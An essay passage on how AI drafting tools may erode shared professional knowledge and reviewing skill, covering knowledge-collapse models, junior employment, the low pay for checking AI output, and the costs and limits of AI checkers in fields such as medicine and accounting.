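### Knowledge that belongs to nobody

A profession also has knowledge that no firm or expert owns. A doctor who works out a puzzling case learns what is wrong with her patient, and also a little about medicine that may help others if she shares it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, study what happens when AI provides knowledge about the particular case but not the general knowledge. In their model, people make an effort only to solve their own problems. Better AI advice gives them less reason to make that effort, so they contribute less to shared knowledge.

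Shared knowledge also goes out of date. If *X* measures how precise it is, then

$$\frac{1}{X_{\text{next}}} = \frac{1}{X + \text{new contributions}} + \text{change in the world}$$

Suppose *X* is 10 and the change in the world is 0.02. Contributions of 2.5 per period keep *X* at 10. If contributions drop to 1, *X* falls to about 9 in the next period. People then have less to gain from effort, because knowledge of a particular case is worth less to someone who doesn't understand the general principles. So they contribute even less, and *X* falls further.

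This decline ends in total collapse only if effort is extremely sensitive to its rewards and either the AI is accurate enough or the initial stock of knowledge is low enough. The elasticity of effort has to be above 4, which means that halving the reward cuts effort to less than a sixteenth. Below that elasticity, better AI still reduces shared knowledge but doesn't wipe it out. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes summaries of the model for often leaving this condition out.

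Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that effort may change less in medicine as AI tools improve, because doctors have to complete a minimum number of years of training whatever tools they have. Putting practice sessions in a hospital's rota would have a similar effect, since doctors couldn't stop practising just because the drafts had improved.

The basic model also relies on the assumptions that knowledge of a particular case is worthless without general knowledge and that AI adds no general knowledge of its own. The second assumption is doubtful in fields where AI contributes to discoveries, such as protein design. When the researchers let AI generate some knowledge by itself, the worst outcome is a low level of knowledge instead of none.

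In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model has identical cohorts with no overlap between generations, and argues that adding older people would change its results. Real professions do have older members who can teach what they know. But senior doctors who learned to write summaries without AI will retire, so they may only delay a loss of knowledge unless they train equally good successors.

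Some evidence supports the model's first step. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research in which programmers asked and answered fewer questions on the public website Stack Overflow once they could ask AI. This shows that people contributed less to one website, but not that programmers as a group know less.

One remedy in the model is to make AI advice deliberately less accurate, so that people have a reason to keep learning. A hospital could hardly justify giving a patient's doctor worse information for the sake of future doctors. Another remedy is better sharing of what people learn, which is much easier to defend. For example, hospitals could pool the errors they find in AI drafts so that their reviewers learn from each other's discoveries.

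### Junior jobs, and the price of checking

Ide cites five papers in which junior workers have done worse than others in the occupations most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen wrote one of them, and their August 2026 update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, puts employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs 19% below that of their peers. This gap is consistent with AI replacing the work juniors learn from, but it doesn't measure whether those who were hired are learning less.

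Remote work could explain part of the gap. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI need little more than a computer, so people can also do them from home, where juniors are harder to train. Ide describes how Emanuel and colleagues used office closures and later return-to-office orders to study engineers at a large American company. Younger engineers received more feedback when they sat near experienced colleagues, and later wrote better code. A firm that had gone remote might therefore have hired fewer juniors even without AI. Comparing equally exposed jobs done at home and on site would help separate the effects of remote work and AI.

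People who still have work may earn too little from checking to maintain the skill it requires. In *From Producing to Validating*, Rajpal (2026) reports from an ongoing interview study that some clients now generate text with AI and hire freelancers to correct it, for less than they used to pay for original work. These freelancers now correct AI mistakes in the hours they once spent improving their own writing. Rajpal's study is presented in a position paper that doesn't give the number of interviews, so it can't show how common this is.

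Many translators moved from translating texts to correcting machine translations. Clients paid less for corrections, even though fixing a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than writing a new one. Rajpal also cites an experiment in which people paid less for AI-assisted work even when its quality was the same. He argues that clients see correction as work almost anyone can do.

The accounting example suggests why the price might stay low. A practised reviewer is worth $30 more per report than an unpractised one, but a client who can't see reviewers' catch rates has no reason to pay the practised one more. A freelancer who practised at her own expense would never get her money back. If she could show a good score on an independent test with known errors, she might be able to charge for her skill.

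Programmers are becoming reviewers too. In a controlled study of coding agents described by Rajpal, the AI took over more of the writing and debugging, and the programmer increasingly reviewed its output. If a team's AI doubles the number of code changes and its reviewers work the same hours, they have half as much time for each change. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to respond by checking only a sample and relying on automated tests. The reviewers might then get plenty of practice and still let more errors through, because much of the code would go unreviewed.

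### When maintaining the skill is a waste

If machines become better than people at checking drafts, money spent keeping reviewers skilled may be wasted. Few offices pay staff to practise long division so they can check a calculator. Calculators also don't seem to have made people worse at mathematics. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, in which students who used calculators improved their mathematical skills.

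They also describe how quickly AI has overtaken experts on some tests. On a set of graduate-level science questions from 2023, specialists scored 65% and the best model 39%, but models passed the specialists within about a year. In another test, a system built by Microsoft-affiliated researchers correctly diagnosed 80% to 85.5% of 304 difficult medical cases, on which 21 physicians averaged 20%. The physicians weren't allowed search engines or help from colleagues, so the comparison overstates the system's advantage. Both tests also measured the ability to answer questions rather than to find errors in drafts. But models have improved since, and there is no obvious reason why people should remain better at checking.

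Adding a person can make the result worse. Margondai and colleagues discuss a review of 106 experiments on people working with AI and conclude that simply combining the two often does worse than the better of the two alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's language models, but the risk remains whenever a reviewer is less accurate than the software.

In the accounting example, practice raises the reviewer's catch rate by 30 percentage points, so it is worth $1,500 for every error that reaches her. Practice costs $12,000 a year, so it is worthwhile only if at least eight errors a year reach her. If the firm buys a checking program that removes 19 of the 20 errors first, practice saves only $1,500 and is a waste even for a firm that bears all of the damage. The same would be true if the drafting software improved until it made only one error in 1,000 reports. Practice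 would still be worthwhile if the remaining error were likely to cost more than $40,000, as a missed drug interaction easily could.

This calculation assumes that the checking program catches 19 errors out of 20. It may have done so in a test on errors that people planted, but real errors come from the drafting software. If both programs use the same language model, they may make the same mistakes. Suppose ten of the 20 errors arise because neither program accounts for a change in tax law, and the checker catches only the other ten. The firm believes one error is getting through, when ten are. Practice is then worth $15,000 again, provided the reviewer knows about the change.

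Catalini and colleagues make this danger central to their argument against using AI to check AI. They assume that a checker with the same design as the system it checks will share its blind spots, and that alignment with what people want will therefore fall much faster. The size of this effect is also assumed, and it should vary with how the checker works. A simple program can compare every medicine in a discharge summary with the pharmacy's records without using a language model, so it wouldn't share a language model's mistakes. People can have common blind spots too. A whole department may have missed the same change in guidance, and then a second doctor's review wouldn't be an independent check either.

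Somebody also has to find out how good the checker is. Its own stated confidence is a poor guide. In 2024 research cited by Margondai and colleagues, language models' stated confidence was 80% to 100% whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better calibrated, but somebody has to test them. In some fields a program can establish the right answer, for example by verifying each step of a formal mathematical proof. For discharge summaries, the test requires a library of known cases, which has to be built and kept up to date by people who can judge a summary without the software.

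A profession may need far fewer reviewers skilled at judging AI-written drafts than it has now. If 100 firms each spend $12,000 a year on practice, the total is $1.2 million. If they could instead rely on a checker that ten expert assessors test regularly, practice for those ten would cost $120,000, or $1,200 per firm, plus the assessors' pay. That would be much cheaper, and most other reviewers could let their skills lapse.

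However, every firm would benefit from the assessors' work whether or not it contributed, so a regulator or professional body would probably have to collect the money. The assessors would also need successors, and a junior accountant has little reason to spend years learning a skill she expects almost nobody to need, particularly when each correction she makes can help train the software that replaces her. If the firms want anyone to be able to test the checker in 20 years, they will have to pay some juniors to learn to do the work without it.
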